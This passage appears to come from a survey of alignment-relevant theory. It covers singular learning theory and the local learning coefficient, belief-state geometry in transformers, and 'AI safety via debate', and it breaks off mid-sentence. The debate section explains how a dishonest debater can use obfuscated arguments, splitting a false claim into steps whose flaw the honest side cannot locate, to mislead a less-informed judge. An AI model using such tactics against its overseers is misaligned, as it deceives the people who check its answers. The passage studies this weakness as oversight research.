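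A model with two weights, u and v, might have the loss u² + v² or (u + v)². The first loss is shaped like a bowl, and the settings with a loss below ε fill a circle of area πε. The second is shaped like a valley, because the loss stays the same when u rises and v falls by the same amount, and the settings with a loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ near a solution as the exponent that relates the volume of these settings to ε. In the simplest case the volume shrinks as ε^λ, so λ is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the valley, although both losses depend on two weights.

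At n = 10,000, log n is about 9.2, so the complexity term is 9.2 for the bowl and 4.6 for the valley. If both fit equally well, the valley is e^4.6, or 100, times as probable as the bowl. Integrating exactly over the square from −1 to 1 gives a ratio of a little over 110. The two ratios differ because the formula leaves out a constant.

The balance between the two terms changes with the amount of data. Suppose solution A's λ is 1 lower than solution B's, but its loss is 0.001 higher. At n = 1,000, A's lower λ gives it an advantage of 6.9, while B's lower loss gives it an advantage of only 1, so A is more probable. Above about 9,100 data points, B becomes more probable. The theory therefore predicts sudden switches from simpler solutions to more complex ones as the amount of data grows, not as training continues.

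### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume of good settings directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), the value of λ near one trained solution, by moving the weights around and seeing how much the loss rises. Each move combines a small step downhill on a few examples, a pull back toward the trained weights w*, and some random noise. The estimate is

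λ̂ = nβ × (average Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

In the example, the noise raises the loss by an average of 1/(2nβ) for each direction in which the loss curves upward, and doesn't change it along the valley floor. Multiplying by nβ gives the correct values, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the valley.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, for which the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had derived exact coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights, even at solutions found by ordinary training. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) tested a shortcut in the method, which is to use a few examples per step. This removes the guarantee that the estimate is unbiased, but on small test networks the results agreed with those of a slower standard sampler.

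These checks cover few of the networks that people use. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) derived an upper bound on the LLC for more networks with one hidden layer, partly because exact values exist only for special cases. Lau and colleagues had no true value for ResNet18, an image classifier, so they compared estimates from different training runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on new images.

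Without a known answer to check against, researchers also have to judge whether the sampler is working. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tried a grid of settings on a few training runs and inspected the plots. They then discarded the first 2,500 of every 4,000 steps.

### A predicted transition in a toy model

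*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed test, in this line of work, of the theory's predictions about stages of training. Its toy model compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. The model represents each input as an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

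The model has 18 weights, so the traditional complexity term would be 9 log n for every solution. But rotating a hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, so only 17 directions matter and λ is 8.5. A pentagon leaves out one input, which frees three more weights and reduces λ to 7. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and the hexagon 0.048, so the pentagon should be more probable until there is enough data for the hexagon's lower loss to outweigh its higher λ.

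Chen and colleagues calculated that the switch should come at about 600 data points. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, it came between 600 and 700. Watanabe's theorem applies as the number of data points grows without limit and doesn't guarantee accuracy at 600, so the prediction could have failed. Below 400 data points, they could not classify the samples reliably.

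They then trained the model by ordinary gradient descent. The loss levelled off at values that matched polygon solutions, and the estimated LLC rose when the loss dropped. But they never saw a network go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition that the theory had predicted correctly for Bayesian learning.

The main objection to applying the theory to neural networks is that its theorems concern Bayesian posteriors, while developers train networks by gradient descent. As data accumulate, the posterior can shift from one solution to another whatever lies between them, whereas gradient descent has to pass through the weights in between and may meet a barrier. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed only that every transition in gradient descent has a Bayesian counterpart, not that every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in gradient descent. They could not determine from their analysis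 whether two of the transitions they observed had Bayesian counterparts.

The same problem arises in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), which studies "grokking", where a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on new data until a sudden improvement much later. The amount of data stays the same throughout, so Watanabe's formula cannot predict when the improvement will come. The paper uses the theory only to rank the memorising and generalising solutions, and treats the timing as a question about gradient descent.

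Researchers derived formulas for the local learning coefficient (LLC) in small networks that square the input to each neuron. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and dividing the weights out of it by four leaves the output unchanged, so each neuron has one fewer effective parameter than it has weights. In their experiments on modular addition, the estimated LLC tracked the start of generalisation. This makes the LLC a useful measurement, but the theory did not predict when generalisation would start.

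### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the estimator to a language model with 3 million weights. Hoogland and Wang worked at Timaeus, a research organisation that studies AI systems with singular learning theory and whose researchers later joined Resolution. The team trained the model for 50,000 steps, marked the end of a stage wherever the LLC curve levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal workings.

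| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | learned which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | learned common longer sequences and began to use position |
| 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | formed previous-token heads |
| 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | formed induction heads |
| 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | no significant change found |

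Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. A previous-token head passes each token on to the next position, and an induction head uses this to continue a repeated phrase. After "the cat ... the", for example, it raises the probability of "cat". Other researchers had already described this mechanism and ways to measure it.

The LLC worked fairly well here as a measuring instrument. Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries between stages without looking at the model's behaviour, and four of the five stages coincided with a change they could confirm separately. Other random starts gave similar stages. The LLC also did better than simpler, standard measures of the loss's curvature, which did not clearly show the boundaries in a second network that learned to solve linear regression problems. However, the team searched for changes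 only after drawing the boundaries, and they call the evidence "suggestive".

The results do not confirm the theory's explanation for the stages. In stage 3, the loss and the LLC both fell. The same happened in two successive stages for the regression network, where the LLC fell by 12.3 and then 44.1. A solution that is simpler and fits better has a lower F at any n, apart from the smaller terms, so the trade-off between fit and complexity cannot explain these stages. Hoogland and colleagues describe the link between Bayesian learning and training as an analogy. They also had to estimate the LLC during training, although it is defined only at a minimum of the loss.

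### Skalse's criticism

A large network can often fit random labels, so it is not obvious why it usually does well on new data. Some introductions to singular learning theory suggested that this happens because Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low λ, and that these are simple functions that generalise. Joar Skalse objected in *My criticism of singular learning theory* (November 2023) that a low λ need not mean a simple function, because λ depends on how the weights encode functions.

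Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters. One parameter sets the x⁴ term, the product of two others sets the x³ term, and so on up to a product of five for the constant. The simplest function that fits the single data point (1, 1) is f(x) = 1. Skalse argued that f(x) = x⁴ has the lowest λ, however, because it leaves the most parameters free.

Taken literally, the example fails, because with one data point λ is 1/2 for both answers. An example that works is f(x) = ax⁴ + b³, with enough data to tell the functions apart. If the true function is x⁴, the loss rises only as b⁶ when b moves away from zero, which contributes 1/6 to λ instead of 1/2, so λ is 2/3. If the true function is the constant 1, λ is 1. The more complicated function has the lower coefficient, as Skalse said could happen.

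Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who worked on most of these experiments, largely accepted the criticism. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so. He had met people who believed it had explained both. He saw its main value in explaining transitions during training.

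Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam replied that λ already takes the encoding into account, and that Watanabe did prove that for large n, the average error of Bayesian learning on new data is about λ/n. Skalse did not dispute the theorems. He also expected a low λ to go with simplicity in real networks, but regarded this as an assumption that does not follow from the theory.

Skalse rejected the objection about gradient descent because he believed experiments had shown that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. The missing pentagon-to-hexagon transition shows that the two can differ, at least in a toy model. Skalse was more concerned that the theorems require unlimited data. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob similarly argues that with finite data, the error in Watanabe's approximation could grow exponentially with the number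 of weights. One reply to Skalse called the accuracy of the approximation "an empirical question, not something that is settled at the blackboard", and cited the toy model. The toy model experiment supports the approximation for 18 weights, but nobody has run a comparable test on a large language model.

### Susceptibilities and Turing machines

In 2025, researchers at Timaeus extended the method from whole networks to their parts. A susceptibility measures how a part, such as an attention head, would respond if the training data contained slightly more of some token in some context. They estimate it by sampling weights as before, but varying only the weights in that part. For each sample, they record the overall loss and the loss on the chosen token. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between the overall loss and the gap between the two losses.

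Researchers can then group tokens that affect the heads in similar ways. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports 510 interpretable groups in Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights. Of these, 50.8 per cent matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method of interpreting networks. The groups stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. The match with sparse autoencoder features gives some reason to trust the instrument but does not test the theory behind it.

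*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) comes closer to a test. It proves that the length of the shortest description of what a network has learned depends partly on the LLC, which suggests that networks with a lower LLC are easier to compress. In experiments on Pythia models, LLC estimates correlated closely with how well the models could be compressed by methods such as storing the weights less precisely.

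Murfet and Will Troiani gave a more abstract argument in 2025, using Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. They added noise to the programs' codes so that programs became points in a smooth space, and showed that two programs with the same outputs can have different geometry around them. Bayesian learning could therefore distinguish two methods of computing the same answers. It remains a hypothesis that the internal structure of neural networks is reflected in the posterior in the same way.

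### Choosing data to shape a network

If susceptibilities describe how a network responds to its data, a researcher should be able to work backward from a desired response to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried this. For small changes, the response is

dμ = χ dh,

where dh lists the changes to the data, dμ lists the changes in the network's parts, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. Solving for dh gives the smallest change to the data that should have the desired effect.

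Wang and Murfet first used this method to control the induction heads in the 3-million-weight model from Hoogland's study. They used susceptibilities to identify the relevant tokens, then multiplied those tokens' weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. At 0, almost no induction heads formed. At 2 and 4 they formed sooner, and the models trained at 4 often had three, compared with one or two normally. The method had found the right tokens, but most of them were in repeated phrases, so anyone who knew what induction heads do might have made the same prediction without the theory.

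The second experiment tested the theory more directly, using small networks that Wang and Murfet trained to recognize whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network can therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the two counts are equal. Since both rules fit equally well, Watanabe's formula gives more probability to the one with the lower LLC.

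Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find strings that should raise the LLC of one rule but not the other. They added many such strings to the data and trained 100 new networks on each version. A network's accuracy on the strings left out of the data is close to 1 if it learned nesting and close to 0 if it learned counting.

| Strings added | Intended effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
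|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.310 |
| "Almost nested" | raise the LLC of nesting | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| "Almost equal" | raise the LLC of counting | fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count, as predicted. With the "almost equal" strings, more networks learned nesting, also as predicted, but the LLC of counting went down when it should have gone up. The prediction that more networks would learn nesting still came true because the LLC of nesting fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes small ones.

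This is some of the best evidence that the theory can predict the results of gradient descent, because Wang and Murfet chose the data using Bayesian quantities and then trained the networks in the ordinary way. They note that the link between the two remains "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". The clearest result may also have a simpler explanation. An "almost nested" string is wrong only because it has two extra closing brackets, so adding thousands of these strings may simply have taught the networks to count.

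### A test at a billion weights

Other researchers have applied these methods to models of up to 9 billion weights, but without an independent account of what the models' parts did. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, supplied one for Pythia-1B. They gave the model a bracket-matching task and removed each of its 144 components in turn to see how much the predictions changed. From this and other interventions, they identified 26 components that are mostly responsible for the bracket matching. They then compared these effects with the geometry of the loss at 154 points in training.

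At the end of training, ranking the components by estimated LLC gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. During training, changes in the curvature of the loss around a component tracked changes in its effect, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, because comparing a component's curvature with the typical effect of all the components gave almost the same figure, 0.50.

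The experiment also raised doubts about the standard sampler. Under its usual settings, it moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained solution. A pull toward that solution strong enough to prevent this made the samples reflect only the pull, not the loss. The sampler's accuracy on deep linear networks had not revealed this problem.

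When Ji and colleagues kept the samples within a region where the predictions barely changed, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, leaving a remainder of 0.03 per cent at one representative setting. A simpler measure, the curvature of the loss as one scales a component's output, tracked the effect of removing the component far better, with a correlation of 0.97. Ji and colleagues studied only one model and one artificial task. When they repeated the end-of-training comparison on brackets in natural text, its correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

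## Predicting the geometry of belief states in transformers

The local learning coefficient measures how complex a network's solution is, but it doesn't describe what the network represents. According to computational mechanics, a branch of physics about predicting random processes, if a network learns to predict symbols from a process with hidden states, its activations should form a particular shape. A theorist can calculate this shape before training begins. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded the research organisation Simplex to apply this theory to neural networks (Filan, 2024, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*). In their first experiment, the predicted shape was a fractal.

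### Updating a belief about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model produces symbols by moving among states that an observer cannot see. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state makes some symbols more likely than others. The Simplex experiment uses a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. We can name each state after its most likely symbol. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol of its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other symbols with probability 0.075.

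An ideal predictor knows these numbers but still has to work out the current state. Its belief is a list of three probabilities, which it updates after each symbol x:

new belief in j ∝ P(x | j) × Σᵢ (old belief in i) × P(i → j).

The predictor starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first symbol is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next symbol is B, the predictor first allows for a possible move between states, which gives (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). It then multiplies by the chance of a B in each state, which gives (0.058, 0.097, 0.009), and rescales the result to add up to 1, which gives the new belief (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). State B is now the most likely, but because of the earlier A, state A is still much more likely than state C. The same symbols in the opposite order would give (0.593, 0.355, 0.052).

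### From beliefs to a fractal

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Mathematicians call this triangle, and its equivalent for any number of states, a simplex. In Mess3, each symbol's update maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle near one corner, with about a third of the area. Two updates give nine smaller triangles, three give 27, and ten give 59,049, one for each possible sequence of symbols. Repeatedly applying the same three maps makes the reachable beliefs form a fractal, with similar patterns at smaller and smaller scales. Some other processes have only a few reachable beliefs and no fractal.

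Two histories that lead to different beliefs usually imply different futures, so a predictor that treated them alike would eventually make worse predictions. For recurrent networks, which carry one internal state from each symbol to the next, a theorem implies that the best possible predictor must keep all the information that matters for the future. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this implication "much less obvious" for transformers, which process earlier symbols in parallel. The theorem also doesn't require a network to store beliefs in a form that a linear map can recover, and another researcher had hand-built a transformer that solves one of their tasks perfectly without doing so. The claim that trained transformers store beliefs in this form was therefore a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

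### Finding the shape in a trained network

Shai and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 sequences. The network saw only the symbols. They then recorded its activations, the numbers it computes from an input, for every possible input sequence. They used the residual stream, a list of 64 numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. For each sequence they also calculated the ideal belief b, and they used ordinary linear regression to fit

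b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the list of activations, and W and c are the same for all sequences. The result closely resembled the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so the recovered beliefs were typically off by about 0.02.

A linear map from 64 numbers has a lot of freedom, so they tested whether it could have produced the fractal by itself. They fitted the map to 20 per cent of the data and found that it worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. They also shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which keeps the fractal but breaks its connection with the inputs. A map fitted to the shuffled beliefs sent every point to the centre of the triangle. They repeated the analysis at several stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually.

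These controls show that the activations contain information about the beliefs, but a simpler quantity, the next-symbol probabilities, could explain the match. In Mess3, the probability that the next symbol is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, so the next-symbol probabilities form a smaller copy of the same fractal. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that fitting a linear map therefore cannot show which of the two a network represents.

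The 2024 paper addressed this with another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Before each random bit, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the sequences that can follow are different. Distances between points in the network's representation matched distances between beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. For distances between next-symbol probabilities, the R² was only 0.31. However, no single layer contained the full geometry. Shai and colleagues found it only by combining the activations of all the layers, which also gave the linear map several times as many inputs.

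### What an untrained network can do

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many methods, including this one, can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with small transformers trained on processes with four hidden states. A linear map recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.925 when the symbols revealed the state clearly, but it did nearly as well with an untrained network and slightly better with a list of the last four symbols. The table gives the average KL divergence between the true and recovered beliefs, so lower is better.

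| How well symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Recent symbols largely determine the belief in such processes, and an untrained network mixes these symbols together but keeps the information in them. A linear map can then approximate the belief well, even though the network never computed that approximation. Shuffling the beliefs does not detect this problem, because it removes the match for an untrained network too.

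The result means that a high R² is weak evidence unless an untrained network scores much lower. It does not overturn the 2024 finding, in which the fractal became sharper with training. X's networks saw at most 36,000 sequences, counting repeats, while the Mess3 network saw 64 million.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found the predicted fractal in the final activations of Mess3 networks without fitting the activations to the beliefs. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, and plotted the activations along those directions, in some cases after a slight rotation.

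### Deviations that the architecture explains

Piotrowski and colleagues also found a different fractal halfway through a one-layer transformer. An ideal predictor updates its belief one symbol at a time, but an attention head can only add up separate contributions from earlier positions. The team therefore derived a "constrained" belief, which starts from the average belief and adds the shift that each symbol would cause alone. For the sequence A, B in the example above, this gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which is not a valid set of probabilities. The rest of the layer has to move these points into the correct shape.

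The constrained formula matched the intermediate fractal closely when the symbols were only moderately informative, and less well otherwise. It also predicted that a single attention head should fail when x, the probability of moving to each of the other states, is above 1/3. A symbol's influence changes by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, so when x is above 1/3 the influence alternates in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, but two heads can supply the positive and negative parts. In the experiments, networks with one head learned a distorted geometry and predicted worse, while those with two learned the right one. This result is stronger evidence than the match to the intermediate fractal, because Piotrowski and colleagues developed the formula partly from attention patterns they had already seen. The theory gave the wrong sign for the network's initial representations of the first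 two symbols, which remained unexplained.

Another deviation appeared in much longer training. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original experiment. The error in the recovered beliefs fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. But in one network trained for 100 times as long, the error later rose and began to level off.

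A transformer of finite size cannot represent the ideal beliefs exactly. Farrugia-Roberts suggested that the network was approaching a nearby representation it could achieve, and had passed close to the ideal on the way. This model, devised about halfway through the run, correctly predicted the levelling off before it happened, but at least in its simplest form it did not match the curve quantitatively.

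### Processes made of several parts

A model of natural language would need far more hidden states than a transformer's residual stream has dimensions, so the 2024 paper concluded that any representation of beliefs about those states must be compressed. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied one possible form of compression. They ran five processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single symbol. A belief about one process varies in two dimensions, so five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242. They proved that separate beliefs lose no information if the processes are independent once the symbol is known.

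After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, which makes separate beliefs less accurate than a joint one. The activations still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training, and expanded later if there was enough noise. This tendency to represent beliefs separately did not follow from the theorem. In these processes, each belief again corresponds exactly to a set of next-symbol probabilities, so the experiment distinguishes separate from joint representations but not beliefs from predictions.

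Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the theory to processes that respond to each other's outputs. They proved that beliefs about two such processes stay separate if they start out uncorrelated, and recovered both beliefs from a trained transformer with an R² of at least 0.992. To test whether the network used these beliefs, they replaced its belief about one process with the belief from a different history. Its predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implied, though the replacement worked less well for some other processes. They also found that merging some of the symbols can destroy the separation.

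### Large language models

Balcells and colleagues tested the theory on six public language models with up to 9 billion weights. They gave each one a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, without training it on such processes, so the language model had to infer the process from the prompt. Across 40 processes that the models could predict well, a linear map recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

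Overfitting was a greater risk here because one model has 4,096 activations at each position and the researchers fitted each map to only 1,000 positions. A map for that model could have matched any beliefs on those positions perfectly. The researchers scored the maps on 4,000 other positions, where maps fitted to shuffled or random beliefs did very badly. They also chose processes whose beliefs contain more information than the next-symbol probabilities. In two of the four families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-symbol probabilities did. The size of this advantage generally varied across processes as the theory predicted, which would be hard to explain if the models represented only their next-symbol predictions.

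Replacing the beliefs inside the models also shifted their predictions as the theory implies, while inserting random beliefs did not. But each belief includes the next-symbol probabilities, and these alone could have caused the shift. Balcells and colleagues have not established whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. Some processes in a wider set showed no advantage over controls with only short-range patterns. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) suggests another limit to linear maps, since it found that language models represent beliefs about a distribution's mean and spread on smooth, curved surfaces.

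Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known hidden state to generated text. As a language model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring, and occasionally switched to a neighbouring direction. A new model trained on this text tracked the ideal belief about the hidden state with an R² of 0.49. But a control model, trained on text that jumped between the eight states in any order, reached 0.41, so most of the match did not depend on learning the ring's structure.

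The arrangement of the states was better evidence. Jerpelea averaged the new model's activations for each state, using only text from before the first switch so that traces of neighbouring states could not create a ring. The true circular order fitted best of the 2,520 possible, but it ranked near the middle in the control models. The ring accounted for only 38 per cent of the variation among the states.

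Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text with no planted structure. The search found 13 groups of features whose activity seemed to form triangles or tetrahedra. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test, but three controls are weak evidence. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five successes would fall among the real ones about 29 per cent of the time.

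Attempts to steer the model's output did not clearly separate the real groups from the random ones either. Levinson calls the findings preliminary because there were no true beliefs to compare them with, and proposes building datasets of ordinary text in which the hidden states are known.

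## AI safety via debate: from a complexity theorem to trained debaters

Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems. Two systems argue about a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. When a test goes badly, theorists can change the training method as well as the theory, unlike in scaling laws, singular learning theory and computational mechanics, which describe networks that developers already train. Researchers have alternated between proofs and experiments on debate since 2018, probably longer than on any other alignment method.

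### A theorem about optimal play

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The method rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues left the question of where that claim holds to experiments.

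To prove something about the game, they replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such a program can solve only the problems in the class that complexity theorists call P. If Alice proposes a solution and the program only has to check it, the game covers NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Further statements let the game settle harder problems. Under optimal play, Alice wins if

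there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

where q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements in turn, and H is the judge's verdict. By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE has this form. PSPACE contains all the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So debate with optimal play can solve any of them before a polynomial-time judge.

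One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six. She has to say how many are in each half, and answers four and three. Bob knows the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges that half. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second range. Two rounds later, Alice has to defend the claim that a single number, such as 15, is prime, which the judge can check. For a range of a trillion numbers, the debate takes about 40 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

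Bob can win only if he knows in every round which half contains the false count. The theorem assumes optimal play, so Bob always knows this, but for some problems optimal play would require unlimited computing power.

### Judging a digit from six pixels

Language models could not yet hold a useful debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels and could not lie about a pixel's value. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the revealed pixels.

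| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar tried all nine wrong digits for each image and won if any of them succeeded. Committing to a digit in advance still put the liar at a large disadvantage, because it could not change its answer to fit the pixels already revealed.

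The result could have gone the other way, so the experiment did test whether honesty has an advantage before a weak judge. It could not test the assumption of optimal play, because the debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so they already played close to optimally. Their advantage over the judge also came from seeing more rather than reasoning better. Irving and colleagues chose this arrangement because they had few systems more capable than people, and they called for further experiments with human debaters and judges.

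### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for rules that would let people who did not know a subject get correct answers from experts in it. Barnes and Christiano described the results in *Debate update* in 2020. Human debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

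The team kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found new tricks. When debaters gave evasive answers, the team made them state explicit claims and argue about one claim at a time. When debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the team added cross-examination. This lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that has not seen how the debate continued. With human debaters, a teammate played the copy. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which complexity theorists believe is a larger class.

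The team found no rule that stopped the next trick, in which a dishonest debater built an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

Alice claims that a number N is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. Bob knows that her claim is false, because fast tests show whether a number is prime without finding its factors. As in the prime-counting game, Alice then splits her claim in two, saying that N has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. To know which half to challenge, Bob would have to factor N, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he has to guess right about a thousand times in a row. With unlimited computing power, Bob would win easily. The theorem's proof is correct, but it assumes he has that power, which no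 real debater does.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice, since Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They also gave a recipe that works in ordinary logic. To defend a false conclusion F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob does not know which. Alice can split each claim again similarly. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims is false, so any claim the judge examines is 99.9 per cent likely to be true.

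Honest arguments about the physics problems were often long too, and a single error could ruin them. A dishonest critic could therefore insist that there was a mistake somewhere, which is all an honest critic can say about an obfuscated argument. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater on it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, judges can trust only arguments that are short enough to check in full or robust enough to survive many errors. This shrinks the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check.

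Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be too hard to compute. The experiments then showed that people arguing dishonestly could often exploit this in ordinary language, though the evidence was informal. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

### Writing out every step

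*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaced the assumption that had failed. In this version, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited time. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads all of it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step. Alice cannot hide an error, because Bob can check every step in roughly the time it took to write them. For a long legal contract, a person would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

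They proved that, under suitable assumptions, this works for any polynomial-time computation, and that the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. They extended the proof to judges who sometimes answer the same question differently, and wrote the main theorem for that case in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The computer can confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that an AI could write out such an argument.

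The main difficulty, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, is that the steps a person would need may be far too numerous to write down, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano had noticed something similar in human experts, who often know an answer from long experience that they cannot explain to a layperson.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of about a million logic gates can solve the problem, Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge then reads about 23 bits, 20 to find the gate and three to check it. But the theorem again assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not help with obfuscated arguments.

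### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a way to explore only part of a long argument without letting obfuscation back in. Bob no longer has to find the error. He only has to give reasonable odds on where it might be. In the current version, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debate goes as follows:

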